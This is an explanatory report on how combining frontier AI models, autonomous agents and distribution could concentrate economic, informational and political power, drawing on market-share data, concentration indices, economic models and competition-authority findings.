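# Concentration of Power in AI Platforms That Combine Frontier Models and Autonomous Agents

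## What happens when AI models and agents become one platform?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the foundation models that are among the most capable available at the time. An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out several steps for a user with some autonomy. For example, it might compare flights, fill in the forms and buy the ticket. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few other companies now build frontier models, run agents on them and own apps that people use to reach those agents. AI platform convergence happens when one company combines models, agents and routes to users. Competition authorities, campaigners and researchers disagree about how much control this will give those companies over commerce, information and perhaps politics.

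### From chips to users

The supply chain behind an agent starts with chips, many of them from Nvidia. Next are the data centres and cloud services that rent out computing power, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Developers use that computing power to train models. They or other firms then build an agent by wrapping a model in software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The last stage is distribution, in which the agent reaches users through a website, a separate app or a product they already use, as Microsoft's Copilot does in Word.

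Computing costs continue after training because every answer requires running the model again, a process called inference, and an agent runs it many times to complete a task with several stages. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, cites an estimate in its opinion on the agent sector, *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), that a chatbot's answer cost about 4 US cents in 2023, while an agent organising a complex task costs about $1.20 on average in 2026. Companies that sell agents therefore need a steady supply of computing power as well as a good model.

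A firm without its own model can either pay to send requests to another company's model through an API (a connection between two programs) or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run, and find the computing power and engineers itself. The Autorité de la concurrence considers that the API route creates the strongest dependence on a supplier. This route is also very common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, and nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

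Vertical integration means one company operates at several stages of such a chain. Google does this most fully. It designs AI chips, runs data centres, trains Gemini, and puts the Gemini agent into Android, its search engine and its office software. OpenAI and Anthropic make both models and agents but have no phone operating system or office suite to put them in. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, is further down the chain, and its agents run only on OpenAI's models.

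A platform is a product that other companies build on or sell through, on terms set by its owner. Models and agents can both be platforms. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models to Perplexity, whose agent competes with Anthropic's own. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, identifies a conflict of interest in such arrangements, because the model's supplier has a reason to favour its own application. An agent becomes a platform when hotels, shops and newspapers start to depend on it for customers.

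A gatekeeper is a company that others must go through to reach users. In EU law, the term covers only companies that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for their conduct in advance. The DMA applies to a list of "core platform services", and *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* points out that foundation models are not on it.

### From answering to acting

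A chatbot produces text, and the user decides what to do with it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to explain how an agent differs: a chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Staufer and colleagues used a firmer test for their index, with four conditions. An agent had to do most of a task without continuous input, break a broad goal into parts (in practice, use tools at least three times in a row without step-by-step instructions), change things in the outside world, and handle vague or unfamiliar requests.

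Autonomous execution means that an agent takes actions, such as buying, sending or changing files, without a user approving each step. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a five-level scale, from a user who directs everything to a user who only watches. A single product can cover much of this scale. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's 2025 agent, was at the bottom when it answered ordinary questions and near the top when it operated websites, though it paused for approval at checkout. Perplexity's Comet browser did not pause for approval once it had started.

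The move from chatbot to agent took about three years. In November 2023 OpenAI let paying subscribers build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, uploaded files and optional links to outside services. Most of them still only answered questions. In autumn 2024 OpenAI added models that work through a problem in stages before replying, and put web search into ChatGPT. Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and counted more than 10,000 active servers using it by the end of 2025. Agents that work directly on people's files, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, spread through workplaces from early 2026.

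In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents and spreadsheets. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, the company at the same time merged Codex, previously a separate product, into its desktop app and retired its standalone browser, Atlas.

AI companies then released agents for the general public. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, as an app and as a contact that people can message in WhatsApp. Three weeks later OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents for subscribers on its more expensive plans. Each dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan worldwide,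 as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, counts six large companies that have released such agents since the middle of the year (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI). Start-ups such as Instinct are competing too. Whether people will delegate errands to these agents is less certain. The Economist (2026), in *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, notes that Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, disappointed, and adds that the new agents must first prove safe for users and helpful for businesses.

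### One hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a woman in Chicago writes to her agent, "Book me a quiet hotel in Lisbon for the second weekend of March, under $200 a night." This example uses Muse because *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works in some detail. Other agents differ in the specifics.

The agent first has to interpret the traveller's request. Unless it asks her, the provider's software decides whether "quiet" means a side street or thick walls, whether $200 includes tax, and whether an apartment would do. The provider also learns where she is going, when, and the most she is prepared to pay. A traveller would not normally tell a seller her maximum price.

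Next the agent looks up what it has stored about her. Muse keeps preferences from one session to the next, so a bad knee she mentioned in the spring may now rule out hotels without a lift. The provider's software selects which old facts to use, and every correction she makes improves its record of her. *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (Axios, 2026) notes that such changes could make people rely more on ChatGPT and give it more access to their lives.

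The agent then needs to find rooms and prices. It can query a search index, open travel sites in its browser, or use data from companies the provider has a contract with. The provider chooses which of these sources the agent uses, although a website's owner may block the agent. A provider with no search index can pay for access to one from a company such as Google or Microsoft, and that company may then see the query too. If the agent cannot read a hotel's pages, it leaves that hotel out, and the woman has no way of knowing that the hotel was an option. AI companies and retailers are writing common protocols so that machines can read catalogues and checkouts.

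Suppose forty hotels fit a traveler's request. The agent might show her three, or only one. This is the step the provider controls most and the traveler can observe least, because the provider's software sets the order of the list and where it ends. The provider also learns which offer she takes and which she turns down. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, expects that controlling what appears in an agent's answer will give providers more power over where demand goes. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* presents a report by Sally Hubbard, who wants policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation.

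The agent has to log in to her loyalty account with the hotel she picks. If she chooses to give it access, the provider decides how that access works. Meta says it stores credentials so that Muse cannot see passwords. A separate system, Sentinel, issues time-limited permissions and distinguishes reading from changing. The hotel's website records a login, perhaps with no sign that software made it. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented default of disclosing that they were AI, and six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.

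Payment is the newest step. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence found no company that could take a shopper through a whole purchase without her involvement; agents sent her to the merchant's site to confirm and pay. Muse launched less than two months later and pays with the user's card through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, without seeing the card number. It asks for approval before doing anything consequential, which presumably includes paying a hotel bill. The woman therefore still makes the final decision, but on an offer that someone else's software picked. Stripe learns the amount and the merchant, and Meta learns that its suggestion led to a sale. Meta may also earn money from the sale. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Platformer's reporting, attributes to Mark Zuckerberg a plan to fund Muse with a cut of transactions.

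Muse keeps an audit trail of every action and holds the user's data in an isolated virtual machine (in effect, a private computer within Meta's systems). Meta says that it keeps conversations separate from its advertising business. Constantin points out that this is a policy and not yet a property of the system, because at launch Meta had only promised a version whose contents it could not observe. The provider can draw on the record when the user next asks for a hotel, whereas the hotel receives her name and payment but does not see what she compared it with or what nearly put her off. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, an English summary of the French opinion, warns that merchants' service could get worse without such behavioural data.

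With a search engine, she would have done most of this herself. The search company would have interpreted her keywords, chosen and ranked the pages, and placed advertisements among the results. She would have remembered her own knee, opened four or five sites, weighed price against noise, logged in, typed her card number and filed the confirmation email. The ranking would also have limited her less, because she could have scrolled past the top result to see the others. The difference between search and agents is not sharp, since search engines also personalise their results and Google already runs a hotel-comparison service and a payment service. But the agent adds a single provider that is involved at every step and has permission to act.

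### Four kinds of power

People arguing about AI platforms often switch between four meanings of "power". The simplest is market share, a company's portion of users or sales. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world's agent sector in May 2026, under the French authority's broad use of "agent", which includes chatbots.

Market power is the ability to worsen terms without losing customers, for instance by raising prices, adding advertisements or charging hotels a higher commission. A large market share does not prove that a provider has this power. If the woman in Chicago can move to another agent in an afternoon and take her history with her, even a provider with most of the market has to offer her good terms. The Autorité de la concurrence found that people and businesses often use several agents, which limits lock-in, but that moving data between agents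 remains technically difficult.

Control of information is the ability to determine what people see and in what order. The list of three hotels is a minor example, and an agent's summary of the day's news is a more serious one. Political power is the ability to shape what voters, lawmakers or governments do. These two kinds of power don't always accompany market power. A dominant maker of zip fasteners can set its prices but has almost no influence on elections, while a struggling newspaper may influence voters despite having little control over its prices.

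Colville connects all four. He argues that a concentrated market lets a few firms decide what people buy and which news they get, and that control over access to essential services then gives those firms a means of political coercion. Each link needs its own evidence, because market concentration alone doesn't prove that anyone can swing a vote.

The central concern, raised by both Colville and Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*, is that companies already strong in computing power, data and distribution will use those strengths to dominate agents as well. Once people find it hard to leave a platform, a few firms would control much of what people buy and read, which would give those firms more political influence than any private company has had before.

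The main counterclaim is that agents could weaken today's gatekeepers. A newcomer can rent or download a capable model, and people whose agents find things for them have less reason to start at a search engine, a social network or an app store. *Agentic Information Future*, from KGI, a research initiative at Georgetown University, and *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from ICLE, a law-and-economics centre, both take this possibility seriously.

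## How concentrated are frontier models and agents, and why?

The worry about AI platforms begins with the claim that a few companies already supply most of the models and agents in use. This claim is well supported when measured by users, and even better supported when measured by chips and data centres. It is weakest when measured by the models a business could buy, because dozens of developers now sell them and prices have fallen steeply.

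### Who has the users

The Autorité de la concurrence took its figure of 84 per cent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimated shares at the end of May 2026 as 46.4 per cent for ChatGPT, 27.7 per cent for Gemini and about 10.3 per cent for Claude.

These shares count unique users of AI assistants across mobile apps and the web, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who has Claude working all day. The shares don't measure how many purchases or bookings agents made, and they probably miss much of the use of assistants inside other products, such as Copilot in Word or Meta AI in WhatsApp. Shares of completed tasks would be more informative about who controls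 agents, and they might look quite different.

The ranking of AI assistants depends on the measure. According to Sensor Tower, the top three assistant apps by time spent in the first quarter of 2026 were ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, which together accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the total. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Claude was not in the top three, but much of its growth has been on the web, which this measure excludes. It also has the highest share of users who pay for a subscription, at 13 per cent.

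Market shares change quickly. ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026, though its app reached a billion monthly users two months later. Gemini grew from 400 million to more than 900 million monthly users in the year to May 2026, by Google's count, and Claude's share in the United States more than tripled. Some users left ChatGPT on principle. Fortune reports a spike in uninstalls after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February.

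### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually summarise such shares in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, defines it as the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40 per cent of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 per cent each add 400 in total. The agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667.

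The 84 per cent figure alone places AI assistants above that threshold. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the shares are equal, so three firms that hold 84 per cent contribute at least 3 × 28² = 2,352 points. Their actual shares give 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3², or about 3,026, and ChatGPT's share would put the market over the threshold by itself. The remaining 15.6 per cent of the market can add at most about 134 points, because no other firm is bigger than Anthropic on this measure.

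The threshold matters legally only when firms merge. If a merger leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that the merger is illegal, and the companies have to rebut this. Two merging firms with shares a and b raise the index by 2ab, so OpenAI could trigger the presumption by buying a rival with 1.1 per cent of users (2 × 46.4 × 1.1 ≈ 102). The FTC, the other US antitrust agency, confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect. The 1,800-point threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The index for AI assistants exceeds both figures.

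Like market share, a high concentration index doesn't prove market power, and its value depends on how one defines the market. The index can also understate concentration because it treats every company as independent. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, are investors in Anthropic, so Google gains something when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude.

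### The models behind the agents

Nearly all the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a price rise, outage or safety lapse at one of three companies could affect many products at once. The exceptions come from Chinese developers, which run their own models. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among model suppliers, mostly on business platforms.

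The index is biased towards large companies. To qualify, an agent needed heavy search traffic or a popular code repository, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists of prominent AI firms. The index also counts products, not how much people use them, and it predates the strongest open-weight models, which came out in 2026. A count of all agents at the end of 2026 would probably show more variety, though it is hard to guess how much.

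Agent makers have many models to choose from, at least in principle. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. The brief also identifies the models that no rival undercuts on price at the same quality, as measured by common tests. The number of developers with such a model has risen from two to eight in three years. A model usually holds this position for only a few months before a rival offers something better or cheaper.

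Falling prices also suggest that model providers face competition. The OECD's price index adjusts for performance, so a better model sold at last year's price counts as a price cut. By that measure, language models became nearly 80 per cent cheaper between January 2024 and April 2026. A cartel, or a monopolist that feared no competitors, would have had little reason to let prices fall that far.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the OECD's line includes cheap, mediocre models as well as excellent ones, so not all eight developers on it make frontier models. Far fewer developers compete at the top. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in late October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, with Google's Gemini 4 close behind. The lead changes hands, but among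 the same three companies that have most of the users.

The prices are also per token, the fragment of text by which suppliers bill. The Autorité de la concurrence cites research suggesting that an agent's task can take up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. At a fifth of the old price per token, a task that took 1,000 times as many would still cost 200 times what an ordinary task used to cost. The OECD accepts that the effective cost of using AI may be rising for this reason. Cheap tokens help a small firm that wants to add a chatbot to its website much more than one that wants to run agents for millions of people.

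### Chips and data centres

The gap between the largest firms and everyone else is widest in spending on computing. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses regulatory filings and forecasts to compile the capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, of the five companies that build most AI infrastructure.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
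|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Not all of this is for AI, as Amazon's figures include warehouses. But the companies spent about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, and most of the growth since then has gone into data centres. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4 per cent of US national income, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5 per cent for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, although no company has published formal guidance for that year. The OECD, citing Wachter and Wachter, gives a lower 2026 forecast of $660 billion. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre companies together added only about $38 billion in 2025.

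OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they rent most of their computing power. Amazon's plans for 2027 are based partly on commitments to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic with five, using Amazon's own Trainium chips. Two of the three leading agent makers therefore depend on Amazon, which also sells agents.

The OECD's most recent market shares for chips and cloud services are for 2023, which is old for such a fast-moving industry. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, which means an index of at least 8,100. The three biggest cloud companies had 74 per cent of their market, which means an index of at least 1,825, just over the American threshold. Google has since signed contracts to supply its own AI chips to others, with most of the revenue due in 2027, and Amazon's Trainium commitments also take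 business that might have gone to Nvidia. If these efforts succeed, the chip market will become less concentrated, but the new suppliers will be companies that already own clouds, models and agents.

Integration of this kind has a commercial advantage apart from any harm to rivals. Suppose a cloud company charges 30 per cent above its costs, and a model developer adds another 30 per cent. The customer pays 69 per cent above the original cost. A company that does both can add a single margin, charge less than the pair, and still make a good profit. The OECD adds that owners of infrastructure may cope better than small rivals with the current rise in energy costs and tighter financing.

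### Fixed costs and the number of firms

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) begin their explanation of why so few companies are at the top with the costs of a foundation model. Most of the expense is in pre-training, which produces the general model before anyone pays to use it. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and answering one request costs very little. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 10 million users has to recover $100 from each, whereas one with a billion users has to recover $1. The bigger developer can therefore charge less or spend the difference on a better model.

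Frontier models also have economies of scope, meaning that it is cheaper for one firm to make several products than for separate firms to make one each. The same model can edit prose, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. A company that has trained a model for programmers has already done most of the work needed to serve travellers, while a travel specialist with its own model would have to earn back the whole cost from travel.

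A standard model from economics textbooks shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. It goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician of the nineteenth century. Suppose n identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. Each firm then earns S/(n + 1)² before fixed costs, where S stands for the size of the market. Earnings shrink quickly as n grows because every new entrant both takes customers and pushes down the price. If each firm must also pay a fixed cost F, new firms will keep entering until the next one could no longer cover it. Setting S/(n + 1)² equal to F and solving for n gives

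n = √(S/F) − 1,

rounded down to a whole number.

With S = 100 and F = 4, the market supports four firms, each earning exactly 4. If the fixed cost rises to 16, the formula gives 1.5, so only one firm survives. Alone it earns 25, but a second entrant would cut each firm's earnings to about 11, below the fixed cost. If the market then grows to S = 400, it supports four firms again. The number of firms depends on the ratio of S to F, so expensive models lead to monopoly only if costs grow faster than the market.

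Korinek and Vipra make this argument in words. They report that spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of fixed size can support. But they also expect the market to grow, and cannot say whether it will grow faster than the spending.

Newer figures allow a rough check. Three more years at the growth rate they report would multiply the cost of a frontier model by about 30. They put the whole market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic alone was taking in more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. That is more than 20 times the 2023 market, without counting OpenAI, Google or any other company. Revenue is a poor stand-in for S, which is closer to potential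 profit, and the cost trend may not have continued. Still, the market seems to have grown at least about as fast as the cost of competing in it, which would explain why there are still several firms at the top, rather than one or twenty.

The cost of running agents weakens the case for a natural monopoly in models. Korinek and Vipra describe the cost of answering requests as low, but the Autorité de la concurrence finds that a provider's total spending on inference can far exceed its spending on training. Because inference costs rise with use, a small firm spends less on them, and large firms gain less of an advantage than they do from fixed costs. This weakens the case less in cloud computing, where building a data centre is an enormous fixed cost.

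Skilled people also go to the best-funded companies. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, so companies recruit by offering access to computing power. A newcomer usually has to hire from the leading companies and pay extra to persuade people to move.

### Will the market tip?

Market tipping is a shift from several competitors to one or a few, driven by advantages that grow with size. Search engines and social networks tipped in the 2000s, and Korinek and Vipra ask whether the same forces apply to foundation models. Economies of scale and scope clearly do, but network effects, which make a product more useful as other people join, are much weaker. Facebook is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when a friend signs up.

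Users do help each other indirectly, through data. Their questions and corrections help the developer improve the next model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. The OECD, citing the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright among others, lists this loop among the things that can entrench an early lead. Korinek and Vipra consider the loop real but add that such data is not the main source of improvement. They also report an objection from the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional piece of data is worth sufficiently less than the one before.

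Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score rises by ten points whenever its developer's stock of conversations grows tenfold. A leader with 100 million conversations that collects 10 million more gains 0.4 points, while a follower that starts with 10 million and collects the same number gains 3. The follower catches up if it can collect data at close to the leader's pace. If the leader instead has ten times as many users as the follower and collects ten times as much data, both gain 3 points and the gap stays the same. For the leader to pull away through data alone, returns to data would have to diminish more slowly than in this example, or its share of users would have to keep growing.

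ChatGPT's loss of its majority suggests that the advantage from user data has not been strong enough to protect the leader. OpenAI had by far the most users from the start, yet two rivals have matched its models.

People tend to stay with the product they know, and Korinek and Vipra expected this habit to make it much harder for rivals to attract users away. ChatGPT's shrinking share is evidence against strong inertia, though not all of the rivals' gains came from ChatGPT users choosing to leave. Many people were new to AI assistants, as Sensor Tower expected time spent on generative AI apps to more than double in a year. Many others encountered Gemini because Google had put it on their phones. Chatbots are also easy to leave, while an agent that holds a person's history, passwords and standing instructions may not be.

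The last force has no counterpart among the older platforms. AI companies use their own models to write code and run research, so a company with a better model can build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra, who call this an intelligence feedback loop, note that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. If progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader could move further ahead with every generation until nobody else could compete. The extreme case would be a model that can improve itself without human help.

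If that loop were already dominant, one company should be pulling away. The near-tie on Epoch's index in October 2026 suggests that none is, at least among publicly available models. But published rankings lag behind internal progress, because companies can use a model before they release it and can choose who gets it first. Anthropic, for example, initially gave its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models only to a restricted group of organisations because it considered them too good at finding security flaws. A widening lead would therefore appear inside a company before outsiders could measure it. The 2026 evidence is less informative about this force than about any of the others, even though it could be the most important.

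Korinek and Vipra's own paper shows why forecasts about this market should be cautious. In their first draft, from September 2023, they described a market in which GPT-4 had a large technical lead. At the end of that year, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, including spending on Microsoft products that ran on them. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, though it was by then 20 months old and OpenAI had replaced it several times. The gap between the leaders had also narrowed. In direct comparisons, people could be expected to prefer answers from OpenAI's best model over those from Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, only 57.7 per cent of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

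OpenAI had meanwhile cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent, and many observers thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until the price is hardly above the cost of serving one more customer. Customers benefit while it lasts, but it is ruinous for a company with a billion-dollar training bill, because almost nothing is left over to pay for the training.

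The evidence of competition is hard to read as good news, mainly because falling prices and many developers would appear both in a healthy market and in one about to tip toward one or two companies. Digital platforms also went through years of entry, low prices and heavy losses. Investors put up with the losses because each hoped to own the winner, and when the money ran out, one or two companies remained and raised their margins.

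Some start-ups have already dropped out of the competition. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had built its own models, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason. The remaining companies are now investing much more. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five big spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. If demand disappoints, companies with other income, such as Google's from advertising, could outlast those without.

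The evidence from 2024 to 2026 fits a stable group of about three leaders quite well and, on balance, counts against a rapid move towards monopoly. It doesn't rule out a later shake-out, which would probably favour companies that own data centres.

### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to doubt that even three firms could charge what they like. Many hosting firms can compete to sell access to the same model, and nobody can later withdraw the copies or raise the price of the model itself.

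How much this constrains the leaders depends on how far behind the open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, found a gap of about four months in September. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model at least six months behind.

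Mozilla also converts the delay into the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The task length at which closed models succeed half the time has been doubling every 5.5 months. A delay of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When a closed model can do a 12-hour job, an open one can do a job of roughly seven hours, and customers with shorter jobs can use the cheaper open model. Mozilla estimates that open models' task length has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued, but each new closed release has so far reopened it.

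A developer of closed models can therefore charge a premium only for work that open models can't yet do, and only for a few months. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model scored within three points of the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much. Cloutier and colleagues argue that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. They do not think this was true of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. They report that Fireworks, a hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, excluding ChatGPT.

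The effect is larger for businesses than for the public. A software company can swap the model behind its product and keep its customers, but a person who uses ChatGPT on a phone is choosing an app, and few people will set up their own model. DeepSeek ranks among the top three by time spent, which shows that a developer of open-weight models can build a popular app, but open weights didn't prevent three companies from gathering 84 per cent of users.

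The supply of open models also depends on the strategies of a few large companies. Korinek and Vipra explain Meta's decision to give away its Llama models partly by its business, which sells advertising rather than access to models, and partly by its late start, which left it with a model below the frontier that could matter only if it was given away. Meta's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so its largest competitors could not benefit. A company that publishes weights because it is behind may stop once it catches up. Governments can also intervene, often over the safety of releasing powerful models. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against one.

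A firm that replaces Claude with a free model still needs someone to run the model, so it swaps a model supplier for a cloud supplier, and the cloud market is concentrated too. Amazon has good reason to give Ergo away because it can earn money by renting computing power to Ergo's users.

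## What does autonomous execution add to a provider's market power?

A person can easily switch chatbots, or put the same question to ChatGPT and Gemini, compare the answers and follow neither. An agent that acts for her needs her passwords, payment card and standing instructions before it can start, and it leaves her less to check afterwards. This could strengthen the agent's provider in four ways: switching becomes harder, a large agent may get better deals than a small one, completed tasks produce data that rivals lack, and merchants have to go through the agent to reach her. The last is probably the most important, because even a provider with a modest market share could control merchants' access to its users.

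### The cost of leaving

A switching cost is what a user loses by changing provider. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect it to be higher for a general-purpose agent than for a website, because the agent builds up tacit knowledge of its user over years. A user could copy out her dietary rules and frequent-flyer number in ten minutes, but not what the agent has inferred from hundreds of rejected hotels and rewritten emails, because she never put it into words. The Autorité de la concurrence likewise concludes that stored histories make moving to another agent costly and difficult.

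Permissions and workflows also make it harder to switch agents. The user has to log the new agent into each account, decide what it may do there and withdraw the old agent's access. If the old agent reordered her groceries every Thursday, she has to set that up again and watch it for a few weeks. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat such effort as a relationship-specific investment, which loses much of its value outside the relationship. They worry that a website could block an agent after the user has done this work, or demand a share of the benefit for not blocking it. Economists call this hold-up, and people who expect it invest less.

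An agent's provider can exploit the effort it takes to switch. Suppose that switching takes six hours of setting up and checking, and that the user values her time at $25 an hour. Switching then takes time worth $150 to her. Her provider can charge $12.50 a month more than an equally good rival, and she would need a year of savings to make up for that time. Because providers can charge more later, they have a reason to offer new users free months or low prices. These discounts may offset some of the extra that users pay later.

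Companies face higher switching costs than individuals because they connect an agent to their internal systems, write custom skills for it and train staff to use it. Fideres, an economic consultancy, compares this to SAP's business software, which companies rarely abandon because they have spent years adapting it. A rival model would have to be much better to justify starting again, and the leading models rarely differ that much. Kapoor and colleagues add that providers could design their agents to work best with other agents from the same company.

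Lock-in depends largely on where an agent stores its memory, preferences and credentials. OpenClaw runs on the user's own device and stores them there. The user can switch the model behind it from Claude to GPT or DeepSeek with a single command, according to Claw Times, which summarises an analysis by TechPolicy.Press. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes a related distinction between agents that users bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends out for use on its own premises. An agent that the user brings can compare Walmart with Amazon, whereas Amazon has little reason to let its own agent do so. But an agent that works across shops can still tie users to its provider, as Muse ties them to Meta.

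### Better deals for bigger agents

Network effects are weak for chatbots, but *Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) argues that they will be strong for agents that buy things. When many people let one agent choose where to buy, its provider can threaten to steer them all away from a shop. The shop offers better terms to keep these customers, which attracts more users to the agent and increases the provider's bargaining power.

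Agranat and Gal give the example of an agent that represents a quarter of the buyers at Target, an American retailer. Competition law normally requires a much larger share for a finding of monopoly, yet Target could hardly do without those sales. An agent can also combine small shares of different products. One that handles 20 per cent of flashlight purchases, 15 per cent of tomatoes and 10 per cent of mugs can bargain over all three with a shop that sells them.

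One prediction is that a few very large agents will emerge through what network scientists call preferential attachment, in which newcomers join whichever agent already has the most users. Easy switching speeds this up, because people who already use a small agent can move to the one with the best prices.

People's differing tastes work against tipping. Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, study two platforms that connect buyers with sellers. In the version of their model where everyone joins only one platform, they all end up on the same one if

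b_B × b_S > τ_B × τ_S.

Here b_B is what a buyer gains from each extra seller, and b_S is what a seller gains from each extra buyer. The two τ terms measure how strongly buyers and sellers prefer one platform to the other for its own sake. If the gains are 3 and 2 and both preferences are 2, the market tips to one platform, because the product of the gains, 6, exceeds the product of the preferences, 4. If the buyers' preference rises to 4, the product of the preferences becomes 8 and both platforms survive. An agent's memory acts much like a higher τ_B, since each user prefers the agent that already has information about her. This lock-in hurts users who want to leave, but it also makes it harder for one agent to win every user.

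Agranat and Gal support their argument with examples but do not measure any discount that a large agent has won and a small one has not. The threat to boycott a seller also works only if users let the agent choose the shop. If a user asks for a particular lamp from Target, an agent that boycotts Target would fail to carry out her request.

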